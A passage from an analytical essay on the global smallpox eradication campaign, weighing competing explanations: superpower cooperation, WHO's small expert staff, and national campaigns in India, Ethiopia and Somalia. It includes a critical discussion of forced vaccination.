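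At the Assembly of May 1967, Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to continue the donations. By Henderson's account, Venediktov replied that his side had "checked you out", was satisfied that he was an honest man and a good scientist, and would support him fully. Venediktov could not officially promise vaccine for more than a year at a time, but he explained that this mattered less than it seemed, because factories in a planned economy could usually be relied on to meet their annual production quotas. Most of the vaccine supply therefore depended on an informal understanding between the two officials.

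Some of the Soviet vaccine turned out to be ineffective, as did much of the vaccine from other sources. Henderson estimated that perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. He took care not to embarrass the Soviets. He went to Moscow in July 1967, and in a confidential memorandum of October 1968 he told a colleague that any problems with the Soviets should "not be openly discussed", since time and persistence would settle them quietly. He and his Soviet counterparts set up quality controls for vaccine production and vetted Soviet candidates for posts in the programme. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of specimens from the field.

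The two powers also helped Henderson deal with slow governments. Before each Assembly he met both delegations to report on progress, and relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda. He could then raise problems in the meeting and shame the representatives of endemic countries that had done too little. American and Soviet diplomats stationed in those countries pressed uncooperative officials in health ministries and in WHO's regional offices. A government had little chance of playing one power off against the other on smallpox, though it might have done so on most other matters.

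Henderson later described these relations as close to ideal. In a 1998 article whose subtitle called eradication a Cold War victory, he recalled only one real failure. In the programme's last years, a Swedish consultant had encouraged the staff with a passage about the importance of completing the "final inch" of any scientific task, taken from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The phrase became popular in the programme, but Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the final report, insisted that the report not mention Solzhenitsyn.

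Manela thinks Henderson made the collaboration sound smoother than it was, and that the documents show a relationship "more fraught and fragile". He also doubts Henderson's claim to have accepted the Geneva post under duress, citing evidence, including an interview with the CDC's director, David Sencer, that Henderson wanted the post and manoeuvred skilfully to get it. The 1968 memorandum also suggests that the harmony was partly a public appearance that Henderson worked to maintain. But Manela describes few quarrels, so it is unclear how close the arrangement came to breaking down. He accepts Henderson's main point, that the programme could hardly have started without American funds and Soviet vaccine.

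### Little attention and shared credit

Manela attributes this collaboration partly to the Kremlin and the White House taking little interest in the programme once they had approved it. They could not easily use it to put pressure on other governments, as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India. They left the work to middle-ranking officials, who shared a scientific training and agreed on what modern medicine should look like, whatever they thought of each other's politics. This also gave the officials freedom, and few people questioned Sencer when he decided that protecting Americans required diverting CDC staff and money to smallpox in Bangladesh.

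CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a Washington research institute's case study on lessons for US–China relations, also stresses that the experts were left alone. But political neglect can hardly have helped by itself, since the programme was neglected between 1959 and 1966 and achieved little. Political attention was valuable in 1965, when only a president's staff could turn an expert consensus into a commitment. Once the programme had an annual WHO budget and a Soviet production quota, officials could do without political attention.

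Manela also argues that WHO served as "a neutral receptacle for the credit" that neither power would have conceded to the other. The American silence of 1958 and 1959 supports him, because American delegates had no medical objection to ending smallpox but showed no wish to support a Soviet project. CSIS quotes Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, as saying in 1957 that pursuing American policy through the organisation earned credit for "practicing altruism instead of power politics".

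However, Manela cites no document in which either government raised the question of credit, and both kept a good deal of it for themselves. The Soviet Union sent more than four-fifths of its donated vaccine directly to endemic countries rather than through WHO. The United States ran its African programme under its own name after the White House announced it, and CSIS notes that the programme required American-made equipment. Each government could take credit for its own gifts while WHO took credit for the worldwide result. Manela's claim is more convincing for the campaign's overall leadership, which the Soviets had publicly contested, than for the help each power gave.

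### Whether rivalry caused the cooperation

Smith, who teaches at the US Naval War College, goes further than the historians. He argues that a "great-power concert" achieved eradication, that WHO's leaders opposed it, and that the two powers could have used another organisation if WHO had refused.

The budget vote of May 1966 is hard to fit into this account. Marcolino Candau, WHO's Director-General, had asked for a special smallpox allocation on top of an already increased regular budget. Manela believes Candau expected the rich countries to refuse. They did complain, and France and the United States proposed lower limits. Developing countries voted those down and then passed the full budget with 60 votes, two more than it needed. In a 2020 interview for the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Toynbee Coronavirus Series*, Manela said that the campaign went ahead because of these countries' votes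 and, to a significant extent, against the wishes of the richer ones.

A year after Johnson's pledge, his delegates were resisting the money that the Intensified Programme would depend on. They still supported eradication, but American policy was that WHO should give technical advice, while equipment and supplies came from other agencies, bilateral aid and voluntary gifts. If the great powers had been acting in concert, poor countries would not have needed to outvote the United States.

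Rivalry also hindered cooperation for much of this period. It kept the Soviet Union out of WHO for nearly a decade and made the Americans slow to back a Soviet idea. Collaboration on smallpox did not mean that the two sides trusted each other, since the Soviet Union was secretly developing the virus as a weapon at the same time. Because the rivalry existed in both 1959 and 1965, it cannot by itself explain why American policy changed between those years. The trouble with malaria eradication, the shift in expert opinion and a United Nations anniversary all contributed, and of the new influences only the damage from Vietnam was plainly related to the Cold War.

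Rivalry does explain how people who already wanted eradication got their governments to sponsor it. As Barrett pointed out, the savings from ending vaccination were spread so thinly that nobody lobbied for them. But the prestige of sponsoring eradication was valuable to a few people at the top of each government, who had the power to act. Zhdanov and Watt both had medical reasons for pursuing eradication, and each could offer a foreign policy benefit to superiors who had other priorities.

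No one can know whether the sponsors would have come forward without the Cold War. The United States would still have been paying for vaccination, and the Soviet Union would still have had its border with Afghanistan. But those reasons were just as strong in 1953, when Chisholm made his proposal. The Soviet Union was absent, and delegates from nine countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, objected that smallpox was a regional or even local problem and that too little was known about it.

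## The view that WHO staff and technical assistance brought every country in

The two superpowers supplied vaccine, money and diplomatic pressure. Somebody still had to turn these into working campaigns in dozens of countries, most of which had few health workers and many other diseases to deal with. The people who ran the Intensified Programme thought this work was decisive. They believed that most governments in countries with smallpox lacked organisation more than willingness, and that a small expert staff could supply the organisation.

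Fenner, Henderson and colleagues make this case in *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the full WHO history, which runs to more than a thousand pages. All five authors took part in the events. Henderson, Isao Arita and Zdeněk Ježek headed WHO's smallpox unit in turn, Ivan Ladnyi became an assistant director-general of WHO in 1976, and Fenner chaired the commission that certified eradication. They had reason to credit the staff, and most of their complaints concern colleagues elsewhere in WHO, so their praise and their complaints are both worth discounting a little.

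According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the chapter on how WHO ran the campaign, WHO's smallpox staff never had more than 150 professionals in any year, including consultants, and no more than six of them worked at headquarters in Geneva. They promoted programmes in more than 50 countries and at times guided as many as 150,000 workers.

This was still far more than WHO had attempted before 1967. According to *Millions Saved* (2004), the Center for Global Development's collection of health programme case studies, the earlier plan was for governments to find most of the money and staff and for WHO to give technical advice where they asked for it.

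### How a country joined

A unanimous vote in the World Health Assembly did not mean that governments were about to act, partly because delegates who sincerely supported eradication could lack the power to arrange it at home. In 1967, 80% of the delegates came from health ministries. Health ministers were often too junior to sit in the cabinet, and planning departments, whose officials seldom attended the Assembly, often decided how to spend the country's money.

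WHO's smallpox staff therefore had to win over each government separately. No two countries followed quite the same path, but the usual steps were these:

1. The staff urged the health ministry to start a programme. This broke with habit, since most WHO regional offices waited for governments to ask for help. If officials did not respond, the staff sometimes went directly to the head of state or another senior figure.
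2. The government and WHO agreed on a plan of operations. An essay on Bunk, a website of writing on American history, lists the signing of these "country agreements" among the programme's diplomatic tasks. The plan also released money, because WHO could not commit funds until it had a country plan and a list of the supplies needed.
3. The government named one person to be responsible for smallpox, preferably with no other duties. WHO asked for a named person because an office or section could not be held to account in the same way. This worked well except where governments often moved their officials.
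4. WHO sent an adviser, if it could find one. Few epidemiologists were available, and almost none of them had ever seen smallpox. Most new advisers had a week's briefing or less, and learned to recognise the disease on the job with the help of slides and picture folders. They had to spend at least a third of their time in the field, and headquarters sometimes checked their diaries.
5. Vehicles, vaccine and vaccination instruments arrived. Vaccine could leave Geneva within three days of a request, but vehicles often took 12 to 18 months to deliver.
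6. WHO paid some of the "local costs", such as petrol and vehicle repairs. In western and central Africa, governments paid their own staff and the United States paid for almost everything else, but not for petrol or repairs. Quite small sums from WHO filled this gap and allowed the programmes to start.
7. Health units began sending weekly counts of cases to the capital, which sent them on to Geneva. Every two or three weeks, WHO published a report on the programme's progress and problems.
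8. Each May, the governments' delegates met again at the Assembly, where Henderson could raise the problems of countries that had done too little, with the American and Soviet delegations behind him.

None of this was compulsory, but it showed which governments were not acting and gave every government evidence that others were doing their part. Similar evidence helped players reach the best outcome in the laboratory games.

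The evidence was poor at first because governments reported few of their cases. Surveys of people with pockmarked faces later suggested that Ethiopia had reported perhaps one case in 1,000. A country that started searching properly could therefore appear to be doing worse than a neighbour that did not search.

Some countries also reconsidered after joining. In December 1966, weeks before the Intensified Programme began, India decided to end its five-year-old vaccination campaign, although it was reporting more than a third of the world's cases. After WHO appealed, the government agreed to have a joint team assess the situation in late 1967 and draw up another plan. In many other countries, governments and health officials changed so often that WHO staff had to argue for the programme again with their successors.

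### Vaccine and the two-pronged needle

In 1967 WHO staff surveyed the world's vaccine producers and found that good vaccine was not as easy to obtain as WHO had assumed. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a later part of the same chapter, explains that many laboratories did not test whether their vaccine would keep, and that some judged its strength only by vaccinating a group of young children. When WHO's two reference laboratories tested samples, much of the vaccine from developing countries and some from industrialized ones fell below international standards.

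Bad vaccine could be worse than none because it hid failure. In the early 1960s, several countries reported vaccinating half or more of their people every year, yet smallpox remained common. *Lessons and Benefits* attributes this to poor vaccine and poor supervision, and adds that the authorities ignored the warning. They were counting vaccinations, and by that measure the campaigns were going well.

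WHO could not ban poor vaccine, so it helped producers improve. In 1968 it brought together the most experienced manufacturers to write a common manual. Consultants then visited laboratories in the endemic countries, WHO provided equipment, and a Dutch institute supplied virus to start production. Laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada helped test samples, according to *Eradicating Smallpox*, a Harvard teaching case (Rosenberg, Ahmad and Weintraub, 2022).

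Testing also became faster. The standard test measured how much live virus remained after four weeks at 37 °C, which delayed every donation by a month. In 1969 researchers found that any batch with enough live virus after one hour at 100 °C would also pass the standard test. This and other changes cut the time WHO needed to accept and ship a donation from 6–18 months to 6–8 weeks. By 1971 the endemic regions were producing about 250 million doses a year, and every national programme except Brazil's was using vaccine that met international standards. Reserves sometimes fell to a week or two's supply, but no programme had to stop for lack of vaccine.

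The bifurcated (two-pronged) needle, introduced in 1968, reduced the amount of vaccine needed per person. The prongs held enough for one person, and the vaccinator pricked the skin with them several times. A vial that served 20 to 25 people by the older scratching methods could serve four or five times as many with the needle. The gain was smaller in practice because vaccinators had to throw away whatever remained in an open vial at the end of the day. Fenner and colleagues assume two vaccinations per dose. At that rate, the 360 million doses that WHO distributed between 1967 and 1979 were enough for about 700 million vaccinations.

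A thousand needles cost US$5, and health workers could sterilize and reuse them. A villager could learn to vaccinate in 10 to 15 minutes. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, one worker could vaccinate up to 500 people a day, and Wyeth waived its patent royalties to keep the needle affordable.

Good vaccine and the bifurcated needle sharply reduced smallpox in most countries, including some that could not run fully satisfactory programmes. By the end of 1971, only three countries in eastern and southern Africa still had the disease. This strongly supports the claim that the weaker countries lacked resources more than will. It gives less support to the claim that they needed expert management, since some of them got by with good vaccine and ordinary administration.

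### Surveillance and containment

WHO's plan called for vaccinating at least 80% of the people in every area and searching for outbreaks. WHO chose 80% because a well-run campaign could achieve it, not on epidemiological grounds, although it matches the herd immunity threshold for a disease with an R0 of 5.

Henderson brought the idea of surveillance from the CDC, where its chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, had developed it for diseases such as malaria and polio. It involved collecting reports of every case, analysing them, acting on the results and sending them back to the people who had reported the cases. For smallpox, this meant judging a programme by how many cases remained, with a target of zero.

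Eastern Nigeria showed that containment could help even when there was too little vaccine for everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues describe how William Foege, an American doctor working there as a consultant, ran short of vaccine when shipments were late. He sent runners to the villages to ask about smallpox. His team vaccinated the people living in and immediately around each infected house, then used the remaining vaccine in the places where the disease was likely to spread next, which turned out to be centres of trade. Within two or three weeks the outbreaks were shrinking.

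Several features of smallpox let a country stop transmission without the whole country reaching Barrett's threshold. Patients mainly infected people who had long, close contact with them during the first five or six days of the rash, when the illness was easy to see. Those people fell ill 10 to 14 days later, so a team usually had time to arrive. Vaccination could prevent symptoms even after exposure.

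Of the 21 countries in western and central Africa, 17 were free of smallpox within two years of January 1967, including some of the poorest and most heavily infected in the world. Containment probably deserves much of the credit, but the American-supported teams were also vaccinating whole populations with jet injectors, and the results do not show how much each method contributed.

Containment was harder to teach than WHO had expected. Officials understood mass vaccination, which produced large numbers they could report to their superiors. Surveillance required them to look for cases their own campaigns had failed to prevent. WHO staff tried handbooks, practice exercises, regional meetings and on-site training. Some African countries still never fully mastered the method, but they too became free of smallpox.

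From 1974 the programme set measurable standards. Teams were to discover 75% of outbreaks within two weeks of the first patient falling ill and begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. No new cases were to appear more than 17 days after containment began. This last standard tested the team's own work, because people infected before the team arrived would normally fall ill within about two weeks, so a later case suggested that someone had caught smallpox after containment began.

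### Certification

A country that reported no smallpox cases might still have had the disease if nobody was looking for it. Smallpox became endemic again in Iran in 1970 and in Iraq in 1971, but WHO was not certain of this until 1972. A government that stopped vaccinating because its neighbours claimed to be free of smallpox would have taken a serious risk.

The two-year search after a country's last known case reduced this risk. Successive cases came about two weeks apart, so a chain of infection hidden for two years would have run through some 50 generations, and everyone infected would have had a visible rash. WHO also had to establish that monkeypox, a related disease that looks similar in people, was not a serious threat to the programme.

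Health workers also had to show that their searches would have found smallpox if it had been there. They measured how many people knew about the reward for reporting a case; an early poster in Indonesia had offered 5,000 rupiahs. They checked how completely clinics reported other diseases, such as chickenpox, whose rash people often mistook for smallpox. A clinic that reported its chickenpox cases was unlikely to be missing smallpox.

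The international commissions then examined the evidence. *Lessons and Benefits* argues that certification would have "carried little conviction" without an international agency that could call on respected scientists from many countries. This is a stronger case for WHO than its supply of advisers and vaccine, which governments could also get from Washington or Moscow. Washington and Moscow were unlikely to accept each other's word that smallpox was gone.

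Certification also had to cover countries that WHO had not brought in. In 1966 China, East Germany, North Korea and Vietnam either did not belong to WHO or had no direct representation in it. South Africa had stopped taking part. Portugal represented Angola and Mozambique, and Britain represented Southern Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence in 1965 without international recognition. Nobody thought that any of the four communist states had endemic smallpox. Of the four countries in Africa, only Angola was free of it. Until the 1970s WHO found it difficult or impossible to communicate with any of the eight.

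South Africa, Southern Rhodesia and Mozambique were not among the five countries where smallpox was still endemic in September 1973. They appear to have ended transmission with little help from WHO's smallpox staff, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the staff brought every country in. China had done the same a decade earlier. In such cases, WHO's main contribution was to check whether the disease was really gone, as its team did in China.

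Every country had to take part in this final stage, even if it had eliminated smallpox on its own, and WHO did not have good enough contact with all of them until 1979. The Global Commission certified worldwide eradication that December. The commission was an independent panel of scientists from 19 nations, according to captions on Google Arts & Culture.

### Resistance inside WHO

The smallpox staff also had to persuade their own organisation. Marcolino Candau, the Director-General until 1973, doubted that eradication was possible. An expert committee had implied in 1964 that everyone would have to be vaccinated, but Brazil had little or no contact with some tribes in the Amazon. WHO's malaria programme was in serious trouble, and a second failure could damage the organisation's reputation. He also feared that another campaign against a single disease would take money and attention from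 basic health services.

Many scientists shared these doubts. Candau's reasoning about the Amazon was sound if eradication required vaccinating everyone. Only the experience of containment in Africa showed that eradication did not require this.

Under Candau, the smallpox unit had only ten people, including four doctors and four secretaries. WHO refused requests for more staff, partly because member states wanted a small headquarters. The professional staff spent 50% to 70% of their time travelling and seldom met the Director-General until Halfdan Mahler took over in 1973. This left the unit free to change its own policies quickly but made it harder to influence regional directors, governments and donors.

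WHO's regional offices were a larger obstacle. Member states elect the regional directors as well as the Director-General, and a director who wants another term has good reason not to give up money meant for the countries that vote for him. Only the Director-General could move funds between regions, and he seldom did.

By late 1970 the Americas had nearly eliminated smallpox but had US$569,000 budgeted for it. Henderson and the regional staff agreed that the region could hardly spend more than US$300,000 a year. The regional director accepted the analysis but asked for something in return, because he needed more money for malaria. Candau left the allocations as they were, and from 1972 WHO stopped setting aside a specific sum for smallpox, so regional directors could decide how much to allocate to it. Three years later WHO cut its smallpox allocations by 29% while asking governments for special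 donations. Henderson learned of the cut when he received the published budget.

The African region had more countries than any other and some of the weakest health services, but its office gave smallpox to an adviser who also handled tuberculosis or all communicable diseases. When Uganda was acutely short of vaccine, a telex sent through the proper channels took eight or nine weeks. The smallpox staff broke the rules by exchanging copies of important messages directly with the field, and dealt with the shortage within days. In another case, headquarters spent months recruiting a well-qualified candidate, but a regional office assigned him to a different programme.

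The unit also had allies in Milton Siegel, who ran WHO's administration and finances until 1971, and Karel Raska, who directed its work on communicable diseases until 1970. At the end of 1967 the African regional director returned his unspent smallpox money to headquarters instead of releasing it to other regions. The finance staff let the smallpox unit charge earlier expenses to this money, which freed the donations that had originally paid for them. This happened almost every year and gave Henderson a small cash reserve to spend wherever a need arose.

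All this is consistent with the leaders' explanation, because they credit a small group within WHO and not the whole organisation. Their explanation fits less well with western and central Africa, which was the first large area to succeed even though it fell mostly under the weakest regional office. Technical assistance clearly helped there, but the advisers and equipment came mainly from the United States, and WHO filled gaps.

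The small international staff could also achieve a good deal because they could build on existing national health services. Employees of these services did most of the searching and vaccinating, and WHO could neither hire them nor give them orders. Looking back on the programme, Henderson (1987) recommended measurable goals, quality control, the best possible staff and continuing research, and found the ability of national health services to carry out their own programmes "gratifying".

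## The view that endemic states did the work, partly by compulsion

The fourth explanation credits the national health workers, who did most of the fieldwork. Its supporters think the usual history gives too much credit to a few foreigners. In *The improbable victory over smallpox holds lessons for health threats in 2024*, written for The Public's Radio, the physician Céline Gounder complains that the story has been told mostly by white men from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe. She went to Bangladesh in 2022 to find the South Asians who had worked on the campaign. This explanation also gives the endemic countries some of the blame, because some of their campaigns vaccinated people by force.

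### The years before 1967

Drawing on WHO's unpublished files, Bhattacharya and Campani (2019) argue in *Re-assessing the Foundations* that national projects between 1958 and 1967 produced the evidence and agreements that made the Intensified Programme possible. They reject the idea that the campaign gathered strength only once the United States joined it.

India ran trial campaigns in one district of every state in 1960 and 1961, and used the results to justify a national programme in 1962. Pakistan tried mass vaccination in two badly affected eastern districts, home to 7.6 million people, before starting its national campaign in November 1961. Burma was free of smallpox by 1966, helped by good rural health services and some assistance from WHO.

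Governments also bargained over the terms on which they took part. When Argentina joined the Intensified Programme in March 1967, WHO wanted it to use only freeze-dried vaccine, but the government held out for the cheaper liquid vaccine made in Argentina. Brazil let only three medical officers and a statistician from WHO's regional office join its campaign that year. According to research by Gilberto Hochman, summarised by Bhattacharya and Campani, the military government that had seized power in Brazil in 1964 saw a smallpox campaign as a way to gain the international recognition it wanted. Prestige could therefore motivate an endemic state as well as the two superpowers.

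Bhattacharya and Campani claim too much when they describe the World Health Assembly's resolutions as a legally binding agreement. Their example is the Lister Institute, a British laboratory that was reluctant to train a vaccine producer from South Korea but agreed after WHO staff persisted. That was persuasion, since the Assembly's recommendations were not binding. The case figures for these years also give their argument little support. Reported cases rose from about 93,000 in 1959 to 123,000 before falling to 68,000 in 1966, and governments reported so few of their cases that the totals may reflect reporting more than smallpox.

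India's first national campaign shows both sides of the argument. Vaccinators gave 324 million vaccinations in two years, yet in 1963 the country recorded 83,000 cases, more than twice as many as when the programme started. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that vaccinators repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren and factory workers, who were easy to find, but missed many adults in city slums and migrants in the countryside. The campaign gave India thousands of trained workers and a clear understanding of what was going wrong, but it probably could not have ended smallpox without the change of method that followed.

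The archives also complicate the picture of Candau, the Director-General. Henderson remembered him manoeuvring against eradication behind the scenes, but Arita remembered him defending the goal before WHO's Executive Board in 1966. Both could be true if Candau doubted the campaign but had to carry out the Assembly's decision.

### India, 1973–75

India's central government faced a smaller version of WHO's problem. The states had power over public health, so the Ministry of Health in New Delhi could plan a campaign but depended on state governments to carry it out. By 1973 India had nearly 64% of the world's cases, and most of them were in four of its 21 states: Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal.

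Some Indian officials disliked advice from abroad. The health minister told Foege that India did not need outsiders to tell it what to do, because so many Indians knew smallpox. Others, including Dutta, an Indian official whose story KFF Health News tells, were themselves telling policymakers that mass vaccination was failing and that India should switch to searching for cases and containing them. Nicole Grasset, a French-Swiss virologist who led WHO's smallpox unit in New Delhi, wrote personally to the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, who promised support.

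From the summer of 1973, health workers from every programme spent six days a month looking for smallpox. They began by asking questions in schools and markets, while an elephant painted with slogans paraded through the streets to encourage people to report cases. Later they went to every house. Separate teams did the vaccinating, because searchers were less likely to find a case if it meant more work for them. Guards stood at the doors of infected houses to keep patients in and unvaccinated people out. Relatives and neighbours who came to visit the sick, as custom required, could go in once vaccinated.

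By 1974, 50 foreign and 50 Indian epidemiologists were directing this work. Each foreigner had a jeep, a driver and a paramedical assistant who interpreted. Walter Orenstein, an American who worked in Uttar Pradesh, recalled that villagers gave his words more weight than the same words from an Indian, although his assistants had the experience and guided much of what he recommended. About 150,000 people worked on the campaign, some 250 of them from abroad.

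India also controlled which foreigners came and where they went. Bhattacharya (2008), in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, found that foreign epidemiologists needed the central government's permission to enter the country and further paperwork for politically sensitive areas. The government insisted that they work in groups of mixed nationality. Gandhi, despite her support, periodically froze the number of foreigners WHO could hire. M.I.D. Sharma, who directed India's National Institute of Communicable Diseases, told a foreign epidemiologist who was condemning Indian health workers at a meeting, "Let me remind you that this is our country."

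The campaign came closest to failing in Bihar, a state of 62 million people, in the spring of 1974. Better searching had uncovered many more cases, and the state's health minister concluded that the new method was making things worse. The south had drought, the north had floods, and railway workers and half of Bihar's vaccinators were on strike. In May India tested its first nuclear device, and journalists asked why a country that could build one could not control smallpox.

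Senior officials proposed to give up searching and containment and go back to vaccinating everyone. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, an Indian doctor swayed a meeting against this by describing the poor village where he grew up. When a hut there caught fire, he said, people poured water on that hut, not on all the others. The minister gave the programme one more month.

Meanwhile, travellers were carrying smallpox out of Jamshedpur, a steel town in southern Bihar whose railway stations attracted beggars and people looking for work. Infections from the stations caused 300 outbreaks in Nepal and 11 Indian states. J.R.D. Tata, whose company dominated the town, agreed to provide vehicles, doctors and other help worth US$550,000. His support also carried political weight because he backed Gandhi's party and had personal access to her. Campaign workers then barricaded the bridges and main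 roads and diverted trains to a checkpoint. Anyone entering or leaving had to have been vaccinated recently or be vaccinated on the spot.

Cases began to fall in June 1974. The last person to catch smallpox within India fell ill in Bihar in May 1975, and an imported case followed a week later. The government then offered a reward of 1,000 rupees (about US$134), split among the member of the public who reported an outbreak, the health worker who received the report and the medical officer who confirmed it. In the autumn of 1976, 152,000 workers set out to search 668,000 villages. They found 41,000 cases of chickenpox and no smallpox.

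WHO could not have organised searches on this scale with its own staff. The searches depended on a government that could take tens of thousands of employees away from malaria, family planning and other work every month, and on state officials who would release them. In mid-1974 several state administrators refused and demanded that their health workers return to their normal duties.

### Forced vaccination

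In a 1995 article that Bhattacharya and Campani call "path-breaking", the historian Paul Greenough reviewed episodes between 1973 and 1975 in which American epidemiologists working for WHO in South Asia intimidated local health officials and resorted to coercion. *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, in Nepali Times, retells one of his cases, from Bihar in 1975, when health officials arrived at a tribal person's house with the police. Greenough concluded that these methods helped contain outbreaks but caused resentment among health workers and the public. He thought they might also have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

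His cases establish that force occurred and that foreigners took part in it, but not how common it was, because a collection of coercive episodes does not show what happened at the thousands of other outbreaks. The damage to later campaigns is also only a possibility. Testing it would mean comparing villages where teams used force with similar villages where they did not.

Bhattacharya judges that forcible vaccinations were "exceptions rather than the norm", but his research makes it difficult to blame them on a few overzealous individuals. WHO and government correspondence suggests that officials planned them carefully with politicians, police, paramilitary forces and the army. Almost everyone involved played down this cooperation once smallpox was gone, so memoirs and official histories probably understate the amount of force.

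Some of the compulsion was open. The cordon around Jamshedpur made vaccination a condition of travel, and Bihar used military police to protect staff and quarantine infected villages. By 1975 four guards watched each infected house instead of two. Earlier, the campaign had paid poor families a food stipend while they were confined, which made quarantine easier to bear but not voluntary.

People had various reasons to refuse vaccination. The older instruments left painful wounds that often became infected. Some communities, including part of the Jain sect, rejected vaccination on principle, although one Jain leader reluctantly agreed to it after an outbreak among pilgrims. In Bangladesh, vaccinators arrived during a cholera epidemic and could do nothing about cholera, the more urgent disease, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of what malaria programmes can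 learn from smallpox.

Earlier coercion also contributed to the resistance. India's family planning campaign, which ran at the same time, pressed people so hard that many came to fear government health workers. "People's bodies still remember what was done to them," Bhattacharya told California Healthline for *Bodies Remember*. When searchers learned that people were running from government vehicles, they started visiting houses at night.

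### Ethiopia and Somalia

India's government had wanted to end smallpox for years, but Ethiopia's did not want to discuss it. *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, another chapter of the WHO history, traces the refusal mainly to the country's malaria programme, which employed 8,000 people and spent more than US$8 million a year, most of it foreign aid. Ethiopian officials assumed that eradicating smallpox would cost about as much. The malaria programme's American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart told the Minister of Health that a smallpox campaign would ruin the malaria programme, and that the minister should not even meet WHO's smallpox staff. For nearly three years the government declined every request for an exploratory visit.

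The United States was sponsoring smallpox eradication in western Africa at the time, but its officials did not help in Ethiopia. George Lythcott, the senior adviser to the American programme in western and central Africa, was about to travel to Addis Ababa, where he planned to meet Ethiopian officials informally, when American officials cancelled his trip without explanation. A summary on Land Portal, an online research library, says the Ethiopian government disputed that the country had smallpox, although it was reporting several hundred cases a year.

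The change happened partly by accident. In October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate replied favourably to WHO's latest request. Henderson and Ehsan Shafa, WHO's regional smallpox adviser, flew to Addis Ababa immediately. When the minister returned, he was displeased to find them there but allowed them two weeks to write a plan. The programme began in 1971, later than in any other endemic country.

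Until 1975 the Ethiopian government gave the eradication programme little support because only the mild form of smallpox was present. Fewer than 100 Ethiopian health workers, WHO staff and foreign volunteers covered a country of 25 million people, mostly on foot or by mule. More than 85% of Ethiopians lived over 30 kilometres from an all-weather road. In the northern and central highlands, many people resisted vaccination and preferred variolation, an older practice of deliberately infecting someone with material from a smallpox patient. In the south and east, people left notes beside trails asking the teams to come, and some villages invented outbreaks to attract them.

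Two later changes allowed Ethiopia to eliminate smallpox. Asia became free of the disease in 1975, which released money and staff for Africa. The revolutionary government that overthrew the monarchy in 1974 also gave the programme much more support than its predecessor had. Ethiopia's last outbreak ended in August 1976, but by then the disease was already in Somalia.

Somalia's government relied on mass vaccination to control smallpox, according to *The last smallpox outbreaks in the world*, the memoir of a WHO field epidemiologist. This could not work there because vaccinators missed too many people in a largely nomadic population, some of whom resisted vaccination, and cases kept arriving from Ethiopia and Kenya. An outbreak in Mogadishu, the capital, lasted from the late summer of 1976 until January 1977, and smallpox then spread through the south of the country.

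Somalia's government changed its response after the epidemic grew. *Somalia and Djibouti*, the WHO history's chapter on this last episode, dates the emergency programme to May 1977, about eight months after the Mogadishu outbreak began. Somalia then adopted surveillance and containment and offered a reward for reporting cases. CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978) gives 3,234 reported cases in eastern Africa between January and early December 1977. The last natural case occurred that October in Somalia's Merca District.

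Ethiopia and Somalia went to war in July 1977 over the Ogaden, a desert region that nomads crossed freely and could carry smallpox through. In September, smallpox staff from both countries still met in Nairobi with staff from Djibouti, Kenya and Sudan to coordinate their work.

### Whether eradication needed capable governments

No international authority forced a state to eradicate smallpox, but some states forced their own citizens to accept vaccination. A critic could therefore argue that eradication still used government power, but at the national level. India could set up a cordon around Jamshedpur because it had police, railways and laws. On this view, the lack of a world government did little harm because most of the world already had national governments that could compel people.

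Greenough's evidence complicates the distinction between the two levels, because some of the people who applied the pressure were foreigners working for WHO. But they depended on the host state. Bhattacharya points out that WHO's staff would have risked a violent reaction if they had carried out forced vaccinations by themselves, and a government that objected could have refused them entry.

The weakest states are a better test of whether eradication required a capable government. Yemen had been through a five-year civil war and had almost no health services outside its three main towns. Its vaccination campaign, which began in October 1969, reached less than half the population, yet the last known cases had occurred just before it began. Yemen became free of smallpox without an effective government campaign, largely because a severe epidemic between 1957 and 1963, which killed 18,000 people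 by one estimate, had left its survivors immune. Variolation had protected others.

Bangladesh is a different kind of exception. Stanley Music, who worked there on the campaign, told the oral history archive Global Health Chronicles that he and his colleagues set up "a whole parallel system". The government agreed to most of what they asked for but "just stood aside" during the work. In another interview for the archive, Weniger, then an epidemiologist in training, recalled hiring 15 to 30 people at a time off the street to search villages for seven taka a day, then checking that they had done so. Bhattacharya and Campani criticise the archive for treating a few people's memories as a global view, and a Bangladeshi health official might describe the partnership differently. Even in these accounts, local people did most of the searching.

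Foreign staff could therefore make up for some of what a weak government lacked, but only if it let them in. Ethiopia's government blocked the programme for three years by refusing a visit. Outside help could not have replaced a working administration in India, where 135,000 health workers visited 120 million households in 1974.

People who think coercion was marginal say that governments had to organise the work but seldom needed to compel anyone. Daniel Tarantola, who worked in Bangladesh, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) that acceptance of vaccination was usually "very high". He vaccinated himself in front of frightened villagers, perhaps 10,000 times, to reassure them. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* also reports generally strong community participation and treats accounts of resistance as scattered anecdotes. Foege believed that Nigerians came for vaccination more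 because they trusted their own leaders than because vaccinators persuaded them.

Although acceptance was high on average, force could have ended some of the last outbreaks even if it was rare. Containment required teams to vaccinate nearly everyone around a patient, so a few refusals could matter a great deal if they came from households where the virus was still spreading. Bhattacharya gives no count of forced vaccinations, and without one it is impossible to say how many outbreaks would have continued if no one had been forced.

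Ethiopia provides some of the best evidence that widespread force was unnecessary. Resistance was strong in its highlands, central authority was weak, and landlords were often indifferent or hostile to government orders. A small staff still stopped transmission in the country, although it took more than five years.

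## Did the rich states pay?

The endemic countries supplied most of the workers who ended smallpox and bore about two-thirds of the cost. Other countries and international bodies provided the rest, about US$98 million between 1967 and 1979. The campaign was short of money for most of its life, and its first budget only just passed. Barrett's argument implies that the outside money should have been easy to raise, because the United States alone would have gained by paying all of it.

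### The vote of May 1966

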